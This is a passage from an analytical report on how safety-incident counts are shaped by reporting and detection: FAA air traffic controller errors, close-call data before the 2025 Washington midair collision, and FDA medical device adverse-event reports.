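The second change was in how the FAA treated controllers who made mistakes. Between July 2008 and 2010 it introduced the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), a confidential scheme modelled on the airlines' ASAP programmes. ATSAP protects controllers from punishment in much the same way, with similar exceptions. In July 2009 the FAA also stopped recording controllers' names with incidents in its central database.

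These changes could have raised the official count, but ATSAP could also have lowered it, even if it made controllers more open about their errors. The FAA compiled the count from a separate database, and many events in ATSAP reports never appeared there. Filing an ATSAP report usually satisfied a controller's duty to report, so some controllers may have used the scheme instead of telling a supervisor. FAA officials also told GAO that the scheme might have caused some real errors, because controllers who felt less personally accountable might take more risks. Supervisors also had less freedom to order retraining.

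The third change came in July 2010, when the FAA abolished its limits on incidents at individual facilities. It had given towers and radar facilities "not to exceed" numbers to help it meet its national targets, and officials acknowledged that these had encouraged supervisors to under-report less serious incidents. But the end of the limits is a weak explanation for the jump, because only the last quarter of fiscal 2010 came after the change, and the error rate at terminal facilities had already peaked between January and March.

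The fourth change was automatic detection at terminal facilities by the Traffic Analysis and Review Program (TARP), which uses radar data to flag possible losses of separation. The FAA had installed TARP at 150 facilities by fiscal 2010, but in 2011 it was still using the software only for audits, for about two hours a month at some facilities, so TARP probably contributed little to the jump. According to the FAA's reply to its auditors, all terminal radar facilities had the full system by September 2012, and the system was producing ten times as much data on losses of separation as the agency had before.

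In January 2012 the FAA also stopped using the term "operational error". Guzzetti tried to continue the old series and estimated that there might have been up to 2,509 errors in fiscal 2012, compared with 1,895 in 2011. He put the most serious errors at up to 275, compared with 55. He warned that these figures might be inaccurate, and the FAA's new category of "occurrences" may include other kinds of losses. People had probably been missing or not reporting many of the most serious errors before 2012, since a real fivefold increase in one year is hard to believe. Changes in detection may therefore affect counts of serious events too, although serious runway incursions barely changed when their definition widened.

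TARP made small losses of separation easier to notice, but people still had to judge whether an alert was an error, since aircraft may legitimately fly closer together when a controller is using visual separation. The FAA expected a full review of the data to produce another 600 to 900 reports a day, and it had 16 people in three regional offices to investigate them. That was too few to check every loss, so they looked only at cases in which less than 70% of the required separation remained.

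### Where the 653 extra errors came from

The increase from 1,234 to 1,887 errors can be divided into three parts using the Office of Inspector General's figures.

| Part of the increase | Extra errors | Share of 653 |
|---|---|---|
| En route centres | 136 | 21% |
| Reclassified landings in Southern California | 147 | 23% |
| All other errors at terminal facilities | 370 | 57% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

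Errors at the en route centres rose from 353 to 489, or 39%. This is the best evidence that control got worse, because the centres' detection software had not changed significantly. GAO found that their error rate rose by 38%, so extra traffic does not explain the increase. Chance does not explain it either, if errors occur more or less independently. Counts of this size would then typically differ by about 30 between two equally safe years, and the actual difference was 136.

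A ruling added the Southern California landings to the error count. According to the Office of Inspector General, a radar facility there had a waiver that let aircraft landing at the same time fly closer together than normal. The FAA's safety oversight service revoked the waiver in 2010 because it considered the practice unsafe, then reclassified 147 landings as errors. FAA officials told GAO instead that the facility had wrongly applied a waiver for instrument approaches to aircraft on visual approaches. Nothing in either account suggests that aircraft began flying closer together that year. The facility's errors rose from 33 to 189, but would have risen only to 42 without the reclassified landings.

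That leaves 370 extra recorded errors at terminal facilities, where detection depended mostly on people. Terminal facilities recorded 881 errors in fiscal 2009 (1,234 nationally minus the centres' 353). If terminal controllers made no more errors in 2010 than in 2009, all 370 must have come from better detection, more reporting or stricter classification. In that case, these changes together explain up to 57% of the national jump.

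If terminal errors instead really rose at the same rate as errors at the centres, 38.5%, the real increase on 881 would be about 339. That leaves only 31 errors, or about 5% of the jump, to be explained by better reporting. Without the California landings, recorded terminal errors rose by 42%, close to the increase at the centres.

The same figures are therefore consistent with the FAA being mostly right or almost entirely wrong. The share of the jump due to better reporting could also fall outside the range of 5% to 57%, because terminal control may have deteriorated more than control at the centres, or it may have improved. Reporting changes may also have affected the centres' figures. FAA officials told GAO that en route facilities had been asking for fewer incidents to be reclassified, and the officials attributed this to growing confidence that the system would not punish people. If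 this change in reporting explained the whole rise at the centres, and terminal control had not got worse, better reporting would account for 77% of the jump.

One reason to assume similar increases at the centres and the terminal facilities is that both were losing experienced staff. Scovel (2011), the department's Inspector General, told a Senate subcommittee in *Further Steps Are Needed To Address Challenges With the Management and Operations* that veteran controllers were retiring at unprecedented rates. Inexperience could plausibly cause errors at both kinds of facility, although his testimony did not show that it caused the rise.

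A longer comparison is more favourable to the FAA. Between the second quarters of fiscal 2008 and 2011, the error rate rose by 13% at en route centres and by 97% at terminal facilities. Terminal facilities would be expected to show a much larger rise if they had been missing or leaving out many errors and then began to record them. Their grade C errors rose by 135% while their grade B errors fell by 5%, which also suggests that much of the increase came from recording minor events. Grade A errors rose from 5 to 14, which fits this explanation less well, but these numbers are very small.

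The national count of grade A errors rose from 37 in fiscal 2009 to 43 in 2010 and 55 in 2011. The first increase could easily be chance. The second came in a year when total errors rose only from 1,887 to 1,895, so a general increase in reporting does not readily explain it. The 2010 jump in total errors looks larger when measured from fiscal 2009, which had the lowest total of the four years before the jump. The 2010 total was 42% above the average for those four years.

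In 2011 Scovel told the subcommittee it was unclear whether controllers were making more errors or the FAA was counting them better. By 2013 his office had concluded that part of the increase was real, citing the centres. It also noted that managers and controllers at seven of the ten facilities with the largest increases gave reasons other than ATSAP. These included better tools for replaying radar and voice recordings, and closer attention to whether controllers corrected pilots who repeated instructions wrongly.

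Those reasons weaken the FAA's claim about ATSAP, but they support its broader case. Better replay tools help investigators find errors that were already happening, and stricter treatment of misheard instructions adds events to the count. The California ruling also raised the count without showing that control had got worse. Of the auditors' explanations, only the rise at the centres suggests that it did.

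Control therefore probably got worse at the en route centres in fiscal 2010. It may also have got worse at terminal facilities, but working out by how much would require knowing how many errors those facilities failed to record in 2009.

### Errors that left the count

At the radar facility serving Dallas/Fort Worth, managers had kept errors out of the count. In 2005 investigators found that the facility had under-reported errors for seven years because supervisors took controllers' word for what had happened and did not replay the recordings. The FAA promised two years of unannounced inspections but carried out the last one in June 2005. After that, FAA safety staff in Washington and Boston checked some radar data remotely and had the facility fill in a self-assessment, in which the managers reported "100% compliance".

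They had begun to investigate suspected errors but were misclassifying many of them. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008) identified 62 misclassified events between November 2005 and July 2007: 52 operational errors and 10 cases in which an aircraft entered another controller's airspace without proper coordination. Managers had blamed pilots for 39 of the events and called the other 23 "non-events". Fifteen of the operational errors were serious enough for a severity rating of A or B. Blaming the pilot removed an event from the total number of controller errors and, if it was serious, from the number counted against the FAA's target.

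The facility had three radar sensors, and their measurements of the same event could differ by as much as 300 feet. Managers sometimes used data from a sensor that showed enough separation instead of data from the sensor the controller had been using. They also closed some cases on the grounds that controllers and pilots had coordinated before the loss of separation, although the recordings showed that the coordination happened afterwards.

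The investigators found compelling evidence that the misclassification was intentional but could not establish a specific motive. They found no orders from senior FAA officials and no evidence that performance pay played a part. However, the facility's quality assurance manager reported to the managers whose record depended on a low error count. In August 2007, while the investigation was under way, the FAA named the facility its regional "Large TRACON Facility of the Year", an award based partly on the number of operational errors.

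Dallas/Fort Worth was not typical. When the Office of Inspector General checked 372 events at other facilities, it found only three that managers should have recorded as operational errors or proximity events. The 52 hidden operational errors at Dallas/Fort Worth would have added only about 2% a year to the national total. They matter more as evidence about the facility, where managers who were misreporting errors had won an award partly because of their low count.

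A decision at FAA headquarters had a larger effect on the national figures. In August 2011 an airliner abandoned its take-off at Charlotte, North Carolina, and moved to a taxiway for maintenance. Part of the aircraft was still inside the runway's protected area, but controllers allowed 157 take-offs and landings on that runway. The FAA first classified these as runway incursions, then reclassified them as non-events. It cited its interpretation of the definition and the judgement of senior officials that safety had not been compromised.

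Incursions caused by controllers also counted as operational errors. If the FAA had kept the 157 Charlotte events, operational errors would have risen by about 9% in fiscal 2011, instead of the published 0.4%. Guzzetti reported that runway incursions rose by 21% in fiscal 2012, from 954 to 1,150, but the 954 appears to leave out the Charlotte events. If so, adding them back would reduce the increase to less than 4%.

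Charlotte could reasonably be treated as one hazard, because a single badly parked aircraft caused all 157 events. The same reasoning would apply to the 147 California landings, which all came from one procedure, but the FAA counted each of them separately. These two decisions raised the count in one year and lowered it by a similar amount in the next, and neither change reflected a difference in how controllers handled aircraft.

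### A ratio that better detection improves

For fiscal 2011 the FAA replaced its target for A and B errors with a measure called the System Risk Event Rate. A panel of controllers and a pilot reviewed cases where aircraft kept less than 66% of the required separation. They considered how fast the aircraft were approaching each other, how well the controller and pilots recovered, and how likely the event was to happen again. The rate was the number of high-risk events per 1,000 recorded losses of separation, and the FAA's goal was no more than 20.

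The panel's review improved on grading by distance alone, but it still left out some dangerous events. If two converging aircraft were kept apart only by their automatic collision warnings, the event would not qualify for review as long as 66% of the required separation remained. The FAA told GAO that it chose this threshold because of the work each review involved and did not base it on specific risk criteria.

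The denominator was a bigger problem. The old target divided serious errors by the number of operations, which measures exposure. The new one divided high-risk events by the number of recorded losses of separation, which depended on detection and reporting. Suppose the FAA records 2,000 losses of separation, of which 40 are high-risk. The rate is 20 per 1,000, exactly on target. If new software detects 2,000 more minor losses, the rate falls to 10 with no change in safety. If better training then prevents 1,000 of the minor losses, the rate rises to 13.3, even though flying has become safer.

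The actual rate for fiscal 2011 was 24.5 per 1,000, so the FAA missed its goal. In fiscal 2012, as automatic detection spread, the FAA recorded 41 high-risk events among 4,394 losses of separation. That is about 9 per 1,000, though the FAA's own published rate may differ. On these figures, the rate fell by more than 60% in a year.

Most of that fall could have come from the larger denominator. If the 2011 rate was calculated from about 1,900 losses, close to the number of operational errors that year, there were about 47 high-risk events. Going from 47 to 41 is a fall of only about an eighth, which could easily be chance. The actual denominator for 2011 may have been different, since the new measure also included some losses caused by pilots.

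FAA officials had told GAO in 2011 that the goal of 20 dated from when people reported incidents and might be unrealistic once the agency collected data electronically. If the software mainly added minor losses, the goal would become much too easy to meet. The old rate of A and B errors per million operations also depended on people noticing and reporting serious errors, but finding more minor errors could not lower it.

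## What did the recorded close calls near Washington show before the 2025 collision?

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. The collision was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

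The helicopter was flying south on Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The jet was crossing the river to land on runway 33. The controller was relying on visual separation, in which a pilot who can see another aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it. The helicopter's crew twice told the controller they had the jet in sight, and the controller approved visual separation both times. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

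NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that three Army pilots who flew these routes had assumed the altitude limits kept them clear of airliners. FAA staff said the routes were not designed to do that. A helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach to runway 33.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* states that the probable cause included the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach and its failure to review the routes and the available data or to act on warnings. The investigators also blamed the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear, the tower team's workload, and the Army's failure to make sure its pilots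 knew how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

### From none to 390 a month

Before the crash, the Army, the FAA, NASA and the airlines all collected information about close encounters near the airport. Depending on the source, the number of times helicopters and airliners had come close to each other was zero, one or two a month, or more than ten a day. The figures below come from the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

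| Source | What it counted | Period | Total | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army near-miss system | Voluntary reports from the Washington airport area | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Pilots' ASAP reports | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | 1.5 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Same | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 | 0.7 |
| Controllers' ATSAP reports | Same | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 26 | 0.2 |
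| NASA's ASRS | Same | 1988–2024 | 33 | Under 0.1 |
| FAA near midair collision database | Near midair collisions, whatever the aircraft | Jan 1987–Mar 2021 | 30 | Under 0.1 |
| Collision-avoidance alerts picked up on the ground | Instructions to climb or descend, within 10 nautical miles | Apr 2023–Mar 2025 | 366 | 15.3 |
| The same alerts in airline flight recordings | Only those caused by a helicopter | 2021–2024 | 78 | 1.6 |
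| Radar, commercial airplanes and helicopters | Under 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 | 390.1 |
| Same | Under 600 feet sideways and 400 feet vertically | Same | 210 | 5.4 |
| Same | Under 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | Same | 85 | 2.2 |
| Radar, helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 | Within 1,000 feet | Jan 2018–Feb 2025 | 4,067 | 65.6 |
| Same | Within 500 feet | Same | 348 | 5.6 |

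The periods differ, so the averages are only roughly comparable. The count of alerts picked up on the ground continues for two months after the crash, when the FAA had restricted helicopter flights. The averages for Routes 1 and 4 imply 62 months of data, not the stated 86. Leaving out 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic cut air traffic, would give exactly 62, but the NTSB does not explain the difference. Over all 86 months, the averages would be about 47 and 4.

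Pilots' reports of close calls alone averaged just under 18 a year. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) put the average across all the reporting systems at more than 18 a year, a cautious minimum because the same event may appear in several systems. Adding the five civilian averages gives about 30 a year, but that total would be right only if there were no duplicates and the rates had stayed the same.

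The figure of 15 alerts a month includes alerts caused by any kind of aircraft. Analysts confidently identified the other aircraft in only 123 of the 366 cases, and 56 of those aircraft were helicopters. The airline recordings, which isolate alerts caused by helicopters, show 1.6 a month.

### What the 15,214 events were

The largest total, 15,214 events, could include an airliner and a helicopter flying away from each other almost a nautical mile apart, so the magazine FLYING overstated it by describing it as "over 15,000 near misses". In every event, the aircraft were closer than controllers must normally keep them near an airport, but such distances are legal under visual separation, and the radar data do not show when pilots were using it.

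The events occurred during 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings, a rate of about one for every 62 operations. About 96% involved an arriving airplane. If half the operations were landings and no landing had more than one encounter, an airliner came this close to a helicopter on about one landing in 32.

The 85 events in the strictest category amount to about one in 11,000 operations, or 0.009%. (The NTSB's table gives 0.004%, apparently in error.) They may not be the 85 closest encounters, though they are often taken to be. The category excludes a helicopter 500 feet to one side of a jet and 300 feet below it, about 580 feet away, because of the vertical distance. It includes a helicopter 1,400 feet to the side and 100 feet below, which is more than twice as far away. These 85 radar events are unrelated to the 85 pilot reports, and the matching totals are a coincidence.

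Pilots seem to have reported most close encounters or hardly any, depending on the threshold. Their 17.9 reports a year equal 0.4% of the yearly number of radar events within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, 28% of those within 600 feet horizontally and 400 feet vertically, and 68% of those within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. These percentages compare totals without matching reports to events, so they are not the actual shares of events that pilots reported. But they show that calculating such a share requires first deciding which events pilots should have reported.

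CBS News' *Near-daily warning signs about helicopters preceded D.C. midair collision, FAA data shows* found that helicopters on missions similar to the Black Hawk's had come within 1,000 feet of other aircraft 687 times in 52 months. Even if most of those encounters were harmless, the Army's lack of recorded close calls was not evidence that its helicopters stayed well away from other aircraft.

### Why the data did not lead to action

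The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter. The first figures it gave investigators conflicted with later ones, and the NTSB had to set up a group to work out what each system had measured. Without a common measure, the FAA could not easily compare airports or track one airport over time.

The FAA did define a near midair collision as an incident in which a collision was possible because aircraft were less than 500 feet apart, or in which a crew reported that a collision hazard existed. Under the first part, someone has to judge whether a collision was possible. At the same board meeting, Bramble (2026) noted in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the FAA sets no minimum distance for visual separation. Two aircraft could therefore pass 300 feet apart without anyone breaking a rule.

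An automated FAA system scored encounters by distance, predicted closest approach and closing speed. Between June 2022 and May 2025 it flagged 874 events around the airport, including some after the crash. FAA staff reviewed them one at a time, mostly to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none as near midair collisions. Nick Fuller, a senior FAA air traffic official, later said that "most of the operations that we looked into were actually compliant". He may well have been right, but the procedures themselves were dangerous, and a check for compliance could miss that. A reviewer who trusted visual separation would also be less likely to think a collision was possible.

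Between February 2020 and February 2025, collision-avoidance systems on aircraft near the airport issued 13.9 instructions to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. The lower rate made the airport look safer than average, but it excluded close calls at the heights where jets descending over Route 4 were in the most danger. To prevent unnecessary alarms, the systems suppress these instructions when a landing aircraft is below 900 feet. The crew of the jet that crashed received only a milder warning of nearby traffic. About half the commercial aircraft using the airport were not set up to record such warnings, but the others recorded 5,328 caused by helicopters from 2021 to 2024.

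The organisations that could have reduced the danger also saw different parts of the data. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, could not see the FAA's radar measurements of how close aircraft came to each other. The Army did not take part in the national data-sharing programme. If a helicopter had no collision-avoidance equipment, its pilot might never learn that it had set off an alert in an airliner. Homendy reported that one helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been causing alerts.

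A former quality control specialist at the airport's tower told the NTSB that losses of separation, such as improper spacing between arrivals and departures, were common but mostly went unreported. She said managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility "look bad", and that she suffered retaliation for raising concerns. This is one person's account, covering 2018 to early 2022, but other staff also told investigators they feared retaliation. Controllers, however, said they were comfortable using ATSAP, their non-punitive reporting scheme, and they filed about 40 reports a year. Staff may have been less afraid of reporting confidentially than of making the tower's official record worse.

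Pilots in the helicopter's Army brigade filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the crash, and they did not give investigators a reason. Fear does not seem to explain this, since Army pilots said they could raise concerns with their superiors. Many may have seen nothing to report, because a close pass with the other aircraft in sight was normal there.

The tower's controllers had recognised the danger without a reliable count of close calls. In 2013, in the same area as the later crash, a jet came within 200 feet of a helicopter and had to abandon its landing, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. Controllers formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4, and later asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart.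 The FAA adopted neither proposal, and rejected the hotspots because it used that term for places on the ground. It also could not produce records of the annual route reviews that its own rules required. The 2013 near miss alone had given the FAA good reason to examine the route, though better data might have strengthened the controllers' case.

### What changed after the crash

At the NTSB's 2025 hearing, an FAA official said "there were some things that we missed", according to The Air Current. He said the airport had been "really dependent" on visual separation, and stressed that the practice was legal.

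The FAA restricted helicopters around the airport immediately after the crash and removed the stretch of Route 4 beside it from the charts in March 2025. By January 2026 it had removed Routes 4 and 6 entirely and adjusted others. A rule issued that month restricts the use of runway 33 when helicopters are nearby. These measures reduce the reliance on pilots seeing each other, but the early ones did not prevent another close call. FOX 5 DC's *New NTSB report reveals details of near-miss at Reagan National Airport* reports that an Army Black Hawk heading for the Pentagon and an airliner lost separation near the airport on 1 May 2025.

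The FAA has also used radar data to look for similar conflicts elsewhere. Its officials said that close encounters with helicopters at Las Vegas fell by 30% in the three weeks after it acted there. The count is automatic, so a change in pilots' willingness to report would not explain the fall. But three weeks is short, and the drop could reflect chance or fewer flights.

In its final report, the NTSB recommended that the FAA adopt an objective definition of a close encounter, publish a database of such encounters and promptly tell the operators involved. It asked the Army to monitor its helicopters' flight data and find out why pilots were not filing reports.

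### Would a fixed threshold have been enough?

If the FAA had used a fixed threshold and counted every pass within 500 feet, legal or not, it would have found several a month and could have mapped them. After the crash, it mapped encounters at 500 to 1,000 feet, and the collision site was among the places where they clustered.

An airport-wide total could still have hidden the danger at runway 33, because only about 7% of aircraft landing towards the north used that runway and most encounters would have happened elsewhere. To judge the route design, the FAA needed to count encounters separately for each approach and divide each count by the number of times a helicopter passed while a jet was landing. It also needed to decide in advance what rate would require action. The automated system already used more than distance to flag encounters, but this made little difference because reviewers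 were looking for broken rules.

Counts of close passes are even weaker evidence of how well visual separation worked. Each of the 15,214 passes without a collision could have been a success for the control or luck, depending on whether the pilot had seen the right aircraft in time. Radar cannot show this. An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes responded to a controller's traffic advisory before he had seen the other aircraft, if he knew it was far away. A mathematical model cited by Homendy gives a more direct reason to doubt visual separation. In that model, when aircraft are closing at 120 knots in daylight, a pilot's chance of spotting the other one does not reach 85% until 12 seconds before a collision.

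The data on altitude violations came closest to measuring how often a control failed. In the 13 months to the end of January 2025, radar tracked 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4, and 260 of them exceeded the published limit at least once. The data include the total number of tracked flights and do not depend on pilots reporting themselves, which they could not have done if their altimeters read too low. The FAA had not used the data in this way before the crash, and the Army had no system for detecting violations. Even this measure would have missed the flaw in the route, because the 75-foot gap would have remained if every helicopter had obeyed the limit.

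## How have medical device reports misled, and when have they worked?

Most medical devices leave no independent record like the radar data that investigators could use to check reports near Washington. The FDA therefore relies heavily on the reports in MAUDE, its public database, and more than 95% of those come from manufacturers. Researchers and journalists have still tested parts of the reporting record by comparing dates, checking the text of reports against their headings, and obtaining reports that the FDA had not published.

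### Late reports

In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) checked how often manufacturers meet the FDA's 30-day deadline. For 4,432,548 first reports that manufacturers sent between September 2019 and December 2022, they compared when the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with when the FDA received the report.

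Manufacturers sent 71% of the reports on time, 4.5% after 31 to 180 days and 9.1% after more than 180 days. The other 15.5% had missing or impossible dates, such as the FDA receiving a report before the manufacturer learned of the event. BMJ Group's press release for the study, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, put the number of late reports at over 1.2 million, but that total includes the 685,094 reports without usable dates, some of which may have been on time. The number demonstrably late was 600,497, or 16% of the reports with usable dates. These figures also depend on manufacturers being honest about when they learned of an event.

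Late reporting affected death counts less than other counts. About 7% of death reports were demonstrably late, compared with 14% of malfunction reports. But among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk (class III) devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on low-risk (class I) devices.

Three of the 3,028 manufacturers sent more than half of the late reports. Becton Dickinson accounted for 25.2%, Medtronic for 19.5% and Dentsply for 10.1%, according to Schneider (2025), in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*. Becton Dickinson told the trade news site MedTech Dive that it had not delayed reports of customer complaints. It said that after an inspection in March 2020 it had searched 2 million service records going back to 2018 and reported what it found. If that is right, about a quarter of the late reports in the study came from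 one company searching its own files and finding information it had not recognised as reportable.

Late reports also tend to arrive in batches. One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of them, about 42,000. Schneider noted that its on-time reports came in steadily throughout the study, while all its late ones came in the month the company recalled it. A doctor who checked MAUDE just before the recall would have seen too few reports, and one who checked just afterwards might have thought the monitors had suddenly started to fail.

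The study could not establish why manufacturers report late. Some may withhold bad news, while others may be checking the facts first, although the rules don't allow extra time for that. Everhart said in AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025) that manufacturers might be sitting on information, "maybe not in a nefarious way". He suggested making the date of notification compulsory and fining repeat offenders. He also feared that the layoffs of February 2025, which initially removed about 180 people from the FDA's device centre, would mostly affect staff who monitor devices already on sale.

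### 116,000 reports after a recall

In June 2021 Philips recalled millions of ventilators and sleep apnoea machines. The foam that muffled their noise could break down, and users could inhale or swallow the pieces. The FDA's *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* states that between 2011 and April 2021 the company submitted 30 reports that it linked to the foam, none involving an injury or death. By 30 September 2023 the FDA had received more than 116,000 reports, including 561 of deaths, according to Healio (2024).

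The figures below through the end of 2022 come from the FDA and Philips (2023), and those for early 2023 come from the trade magazine 24x7. The monthly averages are approximate.

| Period | Reports | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 to April 2021 | 30 | 0.2 |
| April 2021 to April 2022 | 20,500 | 1,600 |
| May to October 2022 | 70,500 | 11,750 |
| November and December 2022 | 8,300 | 4,150 |
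| January to March 2023 | 6,000 | 2,000 |

Foam that decays with age might cause a few more failures each year, but it could not plausibly cause a rise from one failure every four months to nearly 12,000 a month, followed by a fall to 2,000 a month by the next spring. In 2021, owners learned that the foam could be dangerous. Complaints to Philips rose steeply after its public statements that April and the recall notice in June. People now had a reason to inspect their machines, and anyone with a long-standing cough or a cancer diagnosis could report the foam as a possible cause. Meanwhile, exposure probably fell as owners stopped using the machines or exchanged them.

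The surge therefore shows when people started paying attention to the foam, but it is weak evidence of when the foam failed. If a patient fell ill in 2017 and first connected the illness with the machine in 2022, the report would count toward the 2022 total. The peak came about a year after the recall, which may partly reflect how fast the company processed complaints. To find out when the foam failed, investigators would need to use the dates of the events themselves, or open returned machines of different ages and calculate the share with damaged foam at each age.

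The number of reported deaths did not rise and fall with the total number of reports. According to Medical Design Sourcing, the FDA received 48,000 reports between May and July 2022, of which 44 concerned deaths. In the six months to the end of September 2023, it received only about 11,000 more reports, but the number of reported deaths rose by 176. Neither set of figures shows how many deaths the foam caused, because people who need a ventilator are often already very ill. Philips classed 93% of the 99,000 reports it filed up to the end of 2022 as alleged malfunctions without serious injury.

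The earlier total of 30 was the more dangerous figure because it made the foam problem look negligible. Philips already had thousands of reports when it told the FDA about the problem, according to MedTech Dive's account of a joint investigation by ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*.

Something similar happened with Essure, a permanent birth control implant. Between 2002 and 2013, 32,000 women reported problems to the manufacturer, but the FDA received only 1,023 reports, according to figures in MedTech Dive. *Safety reporting of Essure medical device* (Zou, Davis and colleagues, 2023) found 4,994 reports to the FDA for the first ten months of 2018 alone. Some of the women's complaints may not have met the reporting threshold, so 1,023 out of 32,000 is not the exact share of reportable problems that reached the FDA. But someone who saw only the FDA's two totals might have concluded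 that the implant had become far more dangerous.

Publicity can produce such surges because so many events normally go unreported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals in which about 45% had seen an adverse event involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The results varied widely between surveys and count people rather than events, so they can't be used to calculate the share of events that get reported either.

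### Deaths under other headings

Anyone who files a device report must choose a category for it, such as death, injury or malfunction, and describe what happened. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (Lalani et al., 2021) compared the categories with the descriptions. The study used software to search reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for phrases such as "patient expired", and the software picked out 290,141 reports. Reporters had filed 151,145 of these as deaths and the other 138,996 under a different category or none.

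The researchers then read a random sample of 1,000 reports from the second group and found that 23% described a patient's death. At that rate, the whole group would contain about 31,552 reports of deaths. Adding these to the 151,145 in the death category gives about 182,700 reports of deaths, of which 17% were in the wrong category. ICIJ's *Medical device-related deaths being ‘miscategorized’ in key US database, study finds* states that 23% of the reports about patients who died were under other headings, but the correct figure is 17%, since 23% is the share of the second group that described a death.

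The share can be higher for a single device. Cardiovascular News' *Device deaths are under reported, says research letter* describes a count of 392 deaths among patients with the MitraClip, which treats a leaking heart valve. The people who reported these deaths had filed 97 of them (24.7%) as injuries or malfunctions.

The FDA objected that a report can contain the word "death" and still belong under another heading. Many of the disputed reports concerned high-risk devices, which doctors often use in patients who may die of their underlying illness. That is a fair reason not to treat all 31,552 reports as mistakes. However, the rules require the death heading whenever the device may have contributed to the death or the cause of death is unknown, so reporters need a good reason to choose another heading.

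Whether anyone at the FDA reads a report may also depend on the category it is filed under. Lalani and colleagues wrote that the agency routinely reviews only the reports filed as deaths, while an FDA spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it reviews all of them. The FDA received about 150,000 reports a month in 2021, so if it did review them all, it cannot have done so very thoroughly.

Classifying every report correctly would still not show how many people devices killed. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* uses about 83,000 death-related reports in MAUDE between 2008 and 2017 to estimate that devices cause 8,000 to 10,000 deaths a year in the United States. An allowance for misfiled deaths raises the estimate above 10,000, but it corrects only for misfiling. The estimate could still be too high, because some of those patients would have died anyway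 and several reports may describe the same death, or too low, because other deaths never reach the database.

### Reports the public could not see

Between 1997 and 2019, the FDA let some manufacturers keep certain reports out of MAUDE, its public database. Under the alternative summary reporting programme, a company could ask for permission to send the agency periodic summaries of well-known problems with a device instead of individual reports. The FDA granted 108 of these exemptions, according to *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, by Shuren, then head of its device centre. Deaths still had to go into MAUDE.

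Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who proposed the programme, says in KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* that about 15 staff were reviewing thousands of reports a month, many so alike that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing". Spreadsheets were a sensible way for reviewers to look for new problems or sudden increases in known ones, but they left anyone without access to them with a misleading public record.

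Surgical staplers, which cut tissue and seal it, were among the first devices to qualify. In 2016 companies filed 84 public reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions and sent nearly 10,000 malfunction reports to the FDA's internal database. After a stapler locked up during an appendix operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE, but "there was nothing". He then surveyed leading surgeons and found that more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

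The exemptions also made it impossible to compare manufacturers fairly. Medtronic, which owns the stapler maker Covidien, used them for staplers until July 2017, but its main competitor, Ethicon, said it had never done so. A hospital that compared the two companies' public reports would have been comparing counts made under different rules. Christine Posin, a former manager at a device company, told KFF Health News that sales representatives could print out only the public reports to persuade a doctor to switch products. As the exemptions ended, Medtronic's public reports on staples, which are counted separately from staplers, rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018.

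The FDA revoked the last exemptions in 2019, saying it wanted more transparency, and published the old data. ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* puts the release at more than 6 million reports, while KFF Health News puts it at 5.7 million.

Other exemptions had similar effects. Manufacturers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports sagging organs, could file one public injury report and attach a spreadsheet of as many as 1,175 injuries alleged in lawsuits. Eight of them sent the FDA nearly 12,000 such reports in 2017. In February 2019, the agency showed its advisers 476 adverse events from 2017 for one type of mesh but did not mention the lawsuit reports, according to KFF Health News' *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports*. An FDA spokeswoman said those reports lacked the detail needed to judge whether they were relevant. The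 agency later ordered the manufacturers to stop selling that type of mesh.

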